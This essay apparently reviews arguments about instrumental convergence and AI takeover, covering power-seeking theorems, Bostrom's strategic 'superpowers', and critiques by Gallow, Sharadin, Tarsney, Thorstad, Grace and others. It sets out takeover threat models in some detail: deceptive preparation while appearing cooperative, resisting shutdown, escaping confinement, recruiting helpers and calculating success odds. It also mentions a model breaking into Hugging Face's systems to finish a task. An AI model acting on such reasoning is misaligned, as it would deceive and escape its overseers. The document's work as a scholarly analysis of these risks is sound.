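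The convergence argument therefore doesn't need a total score. But breaking intelligence into parts weakens Bostrom's claim that an agent becomes more likely to recognise useful means as its intelligence increases, because this now depends on which ability increases. A better model of its own situation will help the system understand the maintenance notice, but better arithmetic won't. A system might also have all four parts when it writes software and lack one when it deals with people. Defenders of the argument have to show that the system has all four wherever its aim is threatened, which requires evidence about that particular system.

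### Counting goals

C3 is the claim that some means serve most aims, and several researchers have tried to prove versions of it. The basic idea is a matter of counting. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to a single final state, or continue, which lets it choose among three others:

- switch off: Off
- continue: X, Y or Z

If each of the four states is equally likely to be the one the agent ranks highest, three quarters of possible goals favour continuing, even if none of them includes survival. For any goal that ranks Off first, swapping the value of Off with that of X, Y or Z produces a goal that favours continuing. Each goal that favours switching off therefore has three counterparts that favour continuing.

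Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version for Markov decision processes. In this standard model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that gains the most total reward, where each further step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions $R$:

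$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can get starting from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being there, and the fraction keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to a second state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

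The theorem doesn't depend on how the rewards are distributed. Roughly, suppose one action leads to a region of the graph that contains a relabelled copy of the region another action leads to. Then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearranged versions favour the first action as favour the second. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, and a region with several places to stay contains a copy of that state.

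The same model shows why foresight is essential. If $\gamma$ is 0, an optimal agent considers only the reward of the next state. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, any two possible next states are equally likely to be the better one, no matter how many further states each leads to.

### Dropping optimality

An optimal policy makes the best choice in every state of its environment, so it is a poor model of a system with uneven abilities. A critic could accept the theorem about optimal policies and still object that nobody will ever build such an agent. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. Its theorem is therefore the most useful one for deciding whether instrumental convergence still holds when intelligence is divided into separate abilities.

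Their condition is *retargetability*, which means one can point the decision process at different goals. The process takes some input, such as a utility function or a number. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if for every input that leads to A, some rearrangement of it leads to B. Suppose $n$ different rearrangements do this for every such input, and no two of the resulting inputs are the same. Then among all the rearranged versions of an input, at least $n$ times as many lead to B as lead to A. The proof is the swapping argument again, with $n$ counterparts for each input that leads to A.

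Turner and Tadepalli use a Pac-Man game that ends when Pac-Man dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. An agent that picks the ending with the highest utility chooses death in only two of them, as does an agent that picks the ending with the lowest. An agent that ignores utilities and picks at random survives two times in three. Another takes a number from 1 to 6 as input and dies only if the number is 1. Unlike these agents, which survive in most cases, a "stubborn" agent runs into the ghost whatever its input.

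None of these agents has to be good at anything except bringing about the ending it picks, so the result assumes very little about an agent's abilities. But because it covers so many kinds of agent, it proves less than the paper's title suggests. The random agent usually survives because two of the three endings are fruit, not because it is pursuing survival in any worrying sense. A theorem that applies to this agent cannot show that a system will notice a new threat, plan around it or give something up to remove it. To do those things, a system still needs lasting aims, a model of its situation, foresight and the capacity to act on what it foresees.

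Uneven abilities can also make a system impossible to retarget, because a missing ability can leave only one outcome within reach. If an agent can't handle the controls well enough to get past the ghost, it dies however its utilities are rearranged. A system that has no way to stop the technician also has only one possible outcome, whatever its utilities are.

For trained systems, the input is the reward function that developers choose, and the training process has to be retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful learning methods will be more retargetable. That seems likely, because customers want systems they can use for many tasks.

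### The cost of pursuing power

So far, the agent has given up nothing by continuing to operate. The philosopher Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom's thesis combines the claim that certain things would be useful to have with the claim that agents will probably pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many ends, but the money wouldn't be worth the time it took to get, and the attempt would probably fail.

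The four-state graph shows how much this matters. Suppose the value of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and that continuing costs the agent $c$ on the same scale. The share of goals that favour continuing is then

$$(1-c) - \frac{1-c^4}{4}.$$

The share of goals that favour staying on is 75% with no penalty, 55% with a penalty of 0.2, and 45% with a penalty of 0.3, so at 0.3 most goals favour switching off.

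Some defenders reply that acquiring resources and technology would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. Gallow is only partly right, because whatever an agent wants, greater skill lowers its risk of failing, and that risk is a major drawback. But the skill has to be in the task at hand, and a system that is more capable in some domains than others may not have it.

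### Random desires

Gallow also tests the thesis with a model of Sia, an ideally rational superintelligent agent whose desires are random. The value Sia places on each possible world has the same expected value and is as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it. The value of one world gives no information about the value of another. Given any two options, Sia is then as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is a plan to gather resources and the other is a plan to leave them alone.

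Gallow does find three biases after developing the model further. One is that, with three or more options, Sia is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. A guaranteed outcome may be very good or very bad, while a gamble over many worlds averages their values and is usually near the middle, so the gamble is less often the best option.

Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between prizes $a$ and $b$, or adopt new desires that would make it choose $a$. Changing its desires leads to one possible world, while keeping them lets it choose the better of two. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three. For the same reason, Sia favours options that leave it more choices later.

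Gallow denies that a preference for more choices amounts to self-preservation. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same decision again. Since roulette can lead to many more choices, Sia will probably play. Gallow adds that a bias towards an option doesn't make the option likely. A person who is asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't at all likely to say either.

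A reader of an earlier draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* found a problem with its main result, which compares whole plans although the convergence thesis is about first steps. In the four-state graph, switching off is as likely to beat "continue to X" as to lose to it, and the same is true of Y and Z, as Gallow proved. Yet three quarters of goals have a best plan that begins with continuing. Similarly, nearly all of Sia's best plans might begin with improving its technology, although any two particular plans are evenly matched. Gallow had already allowed in the exchange that there may be more plans of this kind, but thought they might also leave more to chance, and didn't know which effect would be larger.

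The reader then described a case meant to remove both effects. In it, a list of numbers represents the state of the world, and each action changes one of them by 0.01. An agent that has improved its technology can change a number by 0.1 instead. It has no more actions than before, and nothing is uncertain, but it can reach more distant worlds.

This doesn't help if Gallow is right to assume that the values of different worlds are independent. In that case, a hundred nearly identical worlds are as likely to include an excellent one as a hundred very different worlds, so a longer reach adds nothing. Other commenters reasonably rejected the assumption because similar worlds should have similar values. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, will care little which of two almost identical worlds it gets, but a great deal about reaching one with far more paperclips. Greater reach is useful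 to agents with desires like that, but this defence of convergence then relies on an assumption about what agents want.

### More resources than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. The obvious answer is that the action makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Doing nothing can't be that baseline. Suppose an applicant named Artie will get a job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin finds similar problems with other baselines and concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative.

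This makes the conclusion sound much less alarming. Whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he does the same with poison, but that is no reason to fear him, because he will rarely have to choose between the two. Likewise, pursuing extreme resources promotes almost any goal better than pursuing none, but a machine will seldom face only those options. The more worrying claim, that pursuing extreme resources promotes almost every goal better than pursuing moderate ones, is false. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class should avoid the million.

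Bostrom had considered modest goals, such as making exactly 32 paperclips. An agent with this goal could make them and then keep using resources to check the count. But he says this would happen only if the agent had nothing better to do and the checking had no relevant downside, so even a small downside would be enough to stop it.

Open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, are harder for Sharadin to dismiss, because more resources would always be useful. Sharadin replies that extreme resources are harder and riskier to pursue than moderate ones, and that nobody has shown that most of the goals a superintelligence might have are open-ended. The first reply is good. The second matters less, because developers are unlikely to spend billions on a system with a goal as small as buying gum. They will want systems for large tasks, such as running a business or curing diseases, even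 if these make up a small share of all possible goals.

Sharadin's account also leaves the argument about shutdown largely intact. When a technician is about to switch a system off, the system faces a choice between allowing the shutdown and trying to prevent it. Preventing the shutdown would serve most aims that last beyond that moment, if the drawbacks are small enough.

Sharadin considers another account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. Counting one more grain of sand promotes the goal of counting a whole beach, but having more money doesn't. This account can't cover every means to a goal, since buying a train ticket is a means of getting to Paris but doesn't by itself make the world more like one in which the traveller is there. Sharadin notes that defenders of the account usually combine it with one based on probability.

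Sharadin's and Gallow's objections would be just as strong if intelligence were a single quantity rather than many things. Sharadin says in a footnote that the argument doesn't rely on any particular conception of superintelligence, and Gallow assumes that Sia is ideally rational.

### When power is a default aim

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. In its model, an agent moves through a decision tree and always maximises its expected utility, but we know nothing about what it values except that it isn't indifferent to everything. At each point in the tree, the agent can bring about any of a set of *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. A position offers more power if this set is larger.

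In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that another does, and more. An agent with unknown goals is then more likely to choose the first position. If the first position's set of lotteries extends beyond the second's in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the first, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get the same result by doing nothing.

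Real options are rarely this easy to compare, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict, for every pair, which position an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 expects 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second, so it prefers the second.

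Power, like intelligence, therefore has no scale that suits every agent. Comparisons are clearest when one position offers everything that another does, which is much like dominance. Absolute power avoids this problem because an agent that had it could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position could offer more. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and may predict little about agents in a crowded world where nobody can hope for that much power and trying to get it is dangerous.

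Tarsney lists further limits. An agent might be averse to seeking power, and one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept any suggestion from the others, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

Tarsney also calls the assumption that agents maximise expected utility a substantive one. It is especially demanding for an uneven system, which may weigh risks well in one domain and badly in another. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't need that assumption, but it doesn't show how much an agent would risk for power.

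### From seeking power to catastrophe

C4 concludes that a system tends to pursue power or self-protection, but it doesn't say how far the system will go. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often treat as one:

- Some things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
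- They would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, but Thorstad thinks its defenders mostly support the weakest. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even if certain of getting away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. A machine might also value more than one thing.

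Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues' theorem is at most evidence that agents will avoid shutdown, which falls well short of showing that they would disempower humanity. Another objection concerns how the theorem counts states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. In the four-state graph, replacing Off with ten such states would mean that 10 goals in 13 favoured Dreamland. If the counting argument is sound, designers can make AI safe by adding a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, we can't use the number of states to predict whether it will avoid shutdown.

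Defenders should choose the second answer, which relies on the point made by Gallow's commenters that similar worlds should have similar values. For an agent with aims in the outside world, counting sheep forever is about as useless as being off. But this answer assumes something about the agent's aims, and the counting argument was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

Thorstad also argues that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about what the agent will do. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. Listing the many other ways to harm her doesn't make the person more dangerous either. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know how it came to have its values, which for a machine means how it was trained. A commenter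 on Gallow's draft made a similar point, that the only non-arbitrary way to weight possible goals is by how often actual training would produce them. The theorems don't resolve this objection, and Tarsney acknowledges giving no argument that the goals of real AI agents will be anything close to random.

Defenders then have to show that training is likely to produce dangerous aims. Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys but, when there were plenty of keys, collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that such errors occur in very simple systems and fall far short of catastrophe, while language models understand what people want. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave good moral reasons. Thorstad expects a superintelligence to learn enough about morality to see that shutting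 itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

Thorstad's argument is the only part of the critics' case that depends on how abilities fit together. It assumes that moral understanding will accompany a system's other abilities and govern what the system does. Bostrom had already questioned both assumptions. He argued that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a system could be excellent at instrumental reasoning and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. GPT-4o's answer shows that language models have a good deal of moral understanding, but it is weaker evidence about how they will act. For example, the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems to finish its task could presumably have explained why people shouldn't do that.

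Thorstad is still right that there is a large gap between breaking into a company's systems and disempowering humanity. How far an agent will go depends on what else it values and what it would lose by trying. A takeover is a good means to many ends if it would almost certainly succeed and the agent would lose little, but a bad means to almost any end if it would probably fail. The strong version of C4 therefore depends partly on the takeover argument, since T1 to T3 are about whether an attempt would succeed. A weakness that makes takeover hopeless also removes most of the reason to try, but only if the system knows about the weakness, and it may be bad at judging its own abilities.

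## Bostrom's list of strategic abilities and the argument for takeover

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a machine could take over the world. Rather than rely on a single measure of intelligence, he lists six tasks that matter for gaining power and asks whether a system has the skills for each. A system that does one of them well enough has what he calls a *superpower*. An IQ score wouldn't tell us what an AI could do, he writes, because even one with an IQ of 6,455 might be a bundle of special-purpose programs that answer IQ questions superbly and can do little else. A chess rating would be no more helpful, since winning at chess gives a machine no power over anyone.

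| Superpower | Skills | Use to a system seeking power |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaching distant goals, overcoming intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding people, persuasion | Winning human support, talking its way out of confinement, influencing states and organisations |
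| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Taking computing power, money and infrastructure, escaping confinement |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Military force, surveillance, space colonisation |
| Economic productivity | Any intellectual work that people pay for | Money for influence, services and hardware |

"Well enough" is a very high standard. *Superintelligence 8*, AI researcher Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A program that hacks better than any human doesn't qualify if the world's security engineers, with all their software, can hold it off. T1, the premise that a system's abilities exceed those of its opponents where it matters, is then true by definition in any contest that the superpower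 decides. The open questions are whether any system will ever have a superpower and how far it could get with only one or two.

Bostrom's list omits manual work, although controlling the world would take a good deal of it. He expects a machine to get this work done by using abilities on the list, for example by persuading people, paying them or taking control of robots. His argument therefore depends on a system being able to use the abilities it has to get what it lacks.

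### Turning one ability into others

Bostrom thinks an early AI might resemble the stereotype of a nerd, good at mathematics and programming and bad with people. But if it were good enough at improving AI systems, it could build the skills it lacked, including empathy and political judgement. These skills would be within its "indirect reach". A system that was outstanding only at strategy could gain other skills more slowly, by getting into a position where human researchers chose to improve it.

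Bostrom also doubts that an AI would have only one superpower, because building a machine with any one of them looks about as hard as solving AI in general. He allows that a huge population of human-like minds might be enormously productive and still be poor at strategy, and that a specialised engineering program might design revolutionary machines without understanding anything else. He then questions the second example, since such a program might need broad abilities to interpret requests, foresee how a design would behave in use, cope with unexpected faults and obtain materials. This supports his view that great abilities come in groups, and implies that a system with serious gaps may fall short even in its own speciality.

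Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build a system that can improve AI. Second, the system becomes better at this work than they are and improves itself until it has all six superpowers. Third, it prepares in secret while appearing cooperative, and gathers money, computing power and human help. Fourth, once it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly to remove any opposition. By then it has a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough "to achieve complete world domination".

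Such a lead requires rivals to be far behind. Bostrom looked at six technology races of the twentieth century, including those for the fission bomb, the first satellite and the intercontinental missile, and found that the runner-up was between 1 and 60 months behind. If an AI went from human level to far above it within weeks, even a short lead would be enough. If that took several decades, many projects would advance together. For a transition of intermediate length, the result depends on when progress speeds up. Suppose a system takes nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become far superhuman. A project with a six-month lead finishes in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the point of rapid progress.

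In this scenario, self-improvement has filled the gaps in the machine's abilities by the time it acts. The scenario is therefore of little use for judging a system that is brilliant at some of the six tasks but poor at others, and so would have to find help.

### Replacing a weak ability

The success of a takeover plan with one weak step can depend on whether the system can find a substitute for that step. Suppose a plan has four necessary and independent steps, and the system's chances of completing them are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The plan succeeds with probability $0.9^3 \times 0.1 \approx 0.07$. Perfecting the three strong steps would raise this only to 0.1. But if the system can buy the weak step, or delegate it to someone with a 0.7 chance of completing it, the probability rises to $0.9^3 \times 0.7 \approx 0.51$.

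Using helpers also adds risk. If delegation means involving 20 people, and each has a 2% chance of reporting the plan, the chance that nobody does is $0.98^{20}$, or about 0.67. This lowers the overall probability of success from 0.51 to 0.34. The system is still much better off than without help, but an uneven system has to expose itself to more people than one that can do everything alone.

Human history gives plenty of evidence that substitution works. Nearly everyone who has held great power has lacked most of the skills that power depended on. Stalin, whom Patel discusses, relied on other people to design his tanks. Companies exist partly to combine the skills of people who could not do one another's jobs.

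An AI might get the same benefits with its makers' consent. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) lists reasons why people might free a system or even put it in charge of a corporation: competitive pressure, crime or terrorism, ethical conviction, confidence that it is safe, or desperation, as when someone dying has little to lose. A system that ran a corporation could use its staff, lawyers and factories to make up for its own weaknesses. It might not even need formal authority, since employees might not risk their jobs by going against an AI adviser that had never been wrong.

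AI systems could also seize power together. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales considers a group of systems that pool their abilities, each better than people in a different domain. The group as a whole would need to be broadly superhuman, even if no single system is. Whether the systems would cooperate depends on whether they can do the reasoning that cooperation requires, whether people could offer them a better deal, and whether they have better ways of cooperating with each other than with humans.

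On the other side, Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that what people can buy or delegate depends on their place in society, including whether they have a job, a bank account, legal rights and a reputation. An AI may have none of these, and its owners will probably keep what it earns. Unlike most human employees, it also has the handicap that nobody understands it well enough to be sure of its values. Employers therefore have a reason to give important work to someone else, even if the AI would do it slightly better.

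Readers of Grace's 2014 guide debated a useful test case, an AI that could only trade shares but did so better than everyone else. One feared that it might collect trillions of dollars and give its owners the means to develop more general AI. Another replied that people would close the electronic markets and require buyers to sign paper contracts in person before they would let one trader own everything. That is probably true if the AI's winnings are too visible, but an AI that stopped at a few billion dollars might never provoke such a response and could still buy a great deal of help.

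Some abilities are also harder to buy than others. A system that can't do plumbing can hire a plumber and check whether the tap still leaks. But a system with poor strategic judgement may hire bad advisers and fail to notice. If it can't tell whom to trust with a secret, offering more money won't help. A system's weaknesses are therefore most likely to protect people when they affect its ability to choose and supervise helpers.

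### Several routes

Sotala mainly objects that the usual argument treats superintelligence as a requirement. A machine with only the abilities needed for a takeover would be just as dangerous, even if it were unimpressive at everything else. Sotala calls these abilities *crucial capabilities*, discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and expects that there are others. Critics who dismiss the danger because intelligence has many dimensions are therefore mistaken, since a machine needs to excel only in "the ones we care about".

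T1 needs this reply, but the reply does not specify how capable a system must be to become dangerous. Sotala concedes that this threshold depends on the defences the system faces. It can also depend on the system's position. For example, someone with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary intelligence.

Having several routes to the same result makes that result more likely. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that a disaster requiring several conditions together can't be more probable than the least likely of them, and that a disaster any one of several conditions would cause can't be less probable than the most likely one. If a system has three independent plans, each with the 7% chance from the example above, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.93^3$, or about 20%.

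But the plans may share a weakness. Suppose all three need the same step, and the system's chance of completing it is 0.1. Each plan has a 0.271 chance of failing at one or more of its other three steps, so the chance that any of them succeeds is $0.1 \times (1 - 0.271^3)$, or just under 10%. More routes help a great deal only if some of them avoid the system's weak point. A long list of possible takeover stories is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if every story depends on the same difficult step, such as getting physical work done.

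Sotala also questions whether a machine would wait for a decisive advantage. If two AI systems are both preparing to act, each may lose by letting the other go first. A system that expects a 5% chance of success now and a 2% chance next year should try now, if it has enough to gain. A system might also want only enough independence to protect itself from stronger ones. A weakness that makes takeover unlikely therefore gives less protection when many systems compete than when there is only one, because a competing system may have no safe alternative to a desperate attempt.

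A failed takeover attempt could still do enormous damage. Sotala defines a *major strategic advantage* as a lead sufficient to threaten human society with a catastrophe that might kill ten million people or more. This requires less than world domination, and a system that lacks some of the strategic abilities could plausibly have it. Such a catastrophe would not satisfy T4, the conclusion that people lose control, since the survivors might still be in charge. But people who worry about takeover usually worry about ten million deaths too, and an argument that an uneven system couldn't rule the world doesn't address that risk.

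The last of the four routes to a decisive advantage in Sotala's (2016) *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* involves no attack. AI systems make up more and more of the economy, and people have a growing incentive to turn over control to them. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, similarly distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an open takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it passes a critical threshold. Uneven abilities give little protection against a gradual handover, because people can give each job to whichever system does it best and keep the rest for themselves until a better system arrives. People also do most of what T2 requires, which is turning the systems' abilities into control of resources. But a gradual process leaves people decades to notice what is happening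 and change course.

### Many ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined the AI company Anthropic, makes the argument without superpowers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes an AI that can do roughly what a person can do working remotely from a computer, and no better. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, and assuming the system arrives around 2036, Karnofsky calculates that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the same hardware.

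Karnofsky compares AI systems to a population of skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as the people on Earth, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most people would consider that a serious threat even if none of the attackers were a genius. In this version, T1 is about total numbers and resources, so the advantage no longer has to come from each system's intelligence.

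But copying does not remove the need for breadth. A hundred million copies of a system that can't tell whether a person is lying will all be fooled in the same way, as long as they remain identical. Karnofsky's system doesn't have this weakness, because he assumes it can do almost every intellectual task a human can. He shows that the system doesn't need to be far above human level at anything. An uneven system might do better or worse than his, depending on whether its strengths include finding ways around its weaknesses.

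The copies also have to act together. Bostrom argues that human conspirators have reason to hesitate. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of the 60 might exclude the other 25, and 20 of those 35 might exclude the other 15, so everyone has reason to uphold the existing rules. He thinks a single unified AI would not have this problem. Copies with identical aims might not have it either, but systems that rival companies trained for different purposes could face the same problem as the conspirators.

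Karnofsky starts from the premise that the systems coordinate against people, and leaves the reasons for later posts. He accepts that a balance of power between companies and governments would often be a good safeguard against dangerous technology, but argues that it fails if the AI systems on all sides have more in common with each other than with the people they work for. Coordination is therefore the weakest assumption in his case. His numbers are a good answer to the objection that takeover requires a godlike intellect, but they do not show that hundreds of millions of systems would work for one cause.

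### Gorillas, elephants and mice

Bostrom expects intelligence to bring power mainly because of the history of the human species. He attributes humanity's dominant position to mental faculties slightly better than those of other animals, which let people transmit culture and accumulate technology. He infers that anything much more intelligent than humans could be extremely powerful. His comparison of people's future with the fate of gorillas is a short version of this argument.

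Brock objected in September 2026 that the gorilla comparison merges several claims. The versions that irritate him treat a machine that is better at a task as generally smarter, and a generally smarter machine as able to pursue a future of its own choosing. Bostrom's list partly answers this objection, because it names particular accomplishments and explains how each could bring power. But the list describes what a system could do if nobody stopped it, and Brock asked how the system would prevail over people who may resist. The gorilla comparison doesn't help answer that question, because gorillas did not design human beings or decide how much authority to give them.

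Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had already questioned the history itself. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Davis (2014) points out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than they did afterwards, without a comparable gain in power. A supercomputer might therefore be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse. An elephant has a far larger brain, but it doesn't control what mice do.

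MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Bostrom is thinking of much larger differences than any between two mammals. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. Such speed matters in a conflict, where whoever finishes first often wins. Davis's claim that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine can eventually do the same work, is true of a calculation that nobody is waiting for. Biological evolution could hardly have produced such a speed difference, so its absence among animals is little evidence about machines.

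Speed has limits too, as MIRI concedes in a footnote, because research that depends on building a particle accelerator has to wait for the accelerator. Suppose a weapons project needs 100 days of thought followed by 100 days of experiments. Thinking a million times faster cuts the thought to about nine seconds, but the experiments still take 100 days, and people have that long to notice the project. Speed is therefore most dangerous in contests that are almost entirely thinking, such as hacking or planning, and much less dangerous where something has to be built or tested.

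Davis also objected that Bostrom's argument depends on treating intelligence as one quantity. MIRI answers that Bostrom calls this a simplification and suggests representing a profile of abilities instead. MIRI's *The Problem* likewise predicts that early AI systems will have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills". Both sides therefore agree that a system can be stronger in some abilities than in others. Davis's elephant example still shows that gains in brainpower don't increase power at a steady rate. MIRI's reply gives a reason to expect a large advantage from speed, but it doesn't show how other abilities would combine with speed.

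Grace explains human success differently. In her example, Alice is a genius in the Stone Age and Bob is an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks and furniture from overseas. Most of Bob's advantage comes from discoveries that other people shared and from institutions that let strangers cooperate. If that is where human power comes from, a machine somewhat smarter than a person is unlikely to match a whole society. The Manhattan Project took around a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, joined the work.

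This is a good objection to stories in which a single, mildly superhuman system suddenly invents a new weapon, but it is a much weaker reason for general reassurance. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating with each other, the abilities her own account makes important. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would also be a society of their own. Grace's explanation changes which abilities belong on Bostrom's list more than it changes the conclusion. Bostrom's six abilities do not include learning from others or working in large groups, though he mentions both elsewhere as advantages machines may have.

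### How much of an advantage?

Grace argues that intelligence gives people only a modest advantage over one another. By the figures she cites, someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. She also writes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people are too alike for these comparisons to show much. Grace anticipates this answer by arguing that human ability does not always fall within a narrow range. In chess, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart, and the gap between amateur play and random moves may be no larger.

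In a closed game like chess, with fixed rules and equal starting positions, skill decides nearly everything. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 2,000 points below an opponent should expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. Hacking a poorly defended system may resemble such a game, but winning an election or running a country depends more on the trust and authority that Patel emphasises.

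As Grace says, the takeover argument requires that a more intelligent party end up with more control even when its opponents start with more of everything else. This is a stronger claim than that intelligence is useful, and she knows of no good reason to believe it. Compound growth could be one. If AI systems begin with 1% of the world's resources and increase their holdings by 30% a year, while people increase theirs by 5%, the systems overtake people after about 22 years. But this assumes that the systems keep what they earn. If their owners collect the profits, the same growth makes some people very rich and the systems own nothing. T2 therefore depends as much on who owns the proceeds as on what a system can do.

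Another limit is *headroom*, or how far performance on a task can exceed the human level. No machine can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and weather may be too chaotic for even a perfect forecaster to predict much further ahead. Grace guesses that the tasks that matter have a lot of headroom. Competitive tasks have plenty in one sense, since a player can always be better than their opponent, but if both sides improve, neither gains anything. If the prosecutor and the defence lawyer are both superb AIs, the prosecutor may win about as often as human prosecutors do now.

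### Opponents who also have AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on the step from ability to power. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the view that it is a separate species. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and replace it with two ideas, capability and power. *AI as Normal Technology* attributes human power to the use of tools rather than to raw intelligence. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish uses a diagram from the essay to explain the disagreement. People who fear superintelligence assume that greater capability inevitably leads to greater power, so they look for ways to control a powerful machine. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent capable machines from becoming powerful.

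The charge of incoherence adds little, since Bostrom's list doesn't need the word "superintelligence". The distinction between capability and power is more useful, and matches the one between T1 and T2. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people and organisations will keep control of advanced AI, and that controlling it will become a growing part of human work. Their methods include auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, giving a system only the access its task requires, and formal proofs that software behaves as it should. Davis proposed a cruder method, an off switch built into a machine where the machine can't reach it.

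These methods would make T2 and T3 harder to satisfy if people used them consistently, but control takes money and time. Sotala's list of reasons for releasing an AI begins with economic and competitive pressure, and a company that gives its system wide access may outperform a more careful rival. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in effect, that institutions can change these incentives, as they have with earlier technologies. Their forecast is therefore partly about regulation and corporate behaviour, and no discovery about the nature of intelligence could confirm it.

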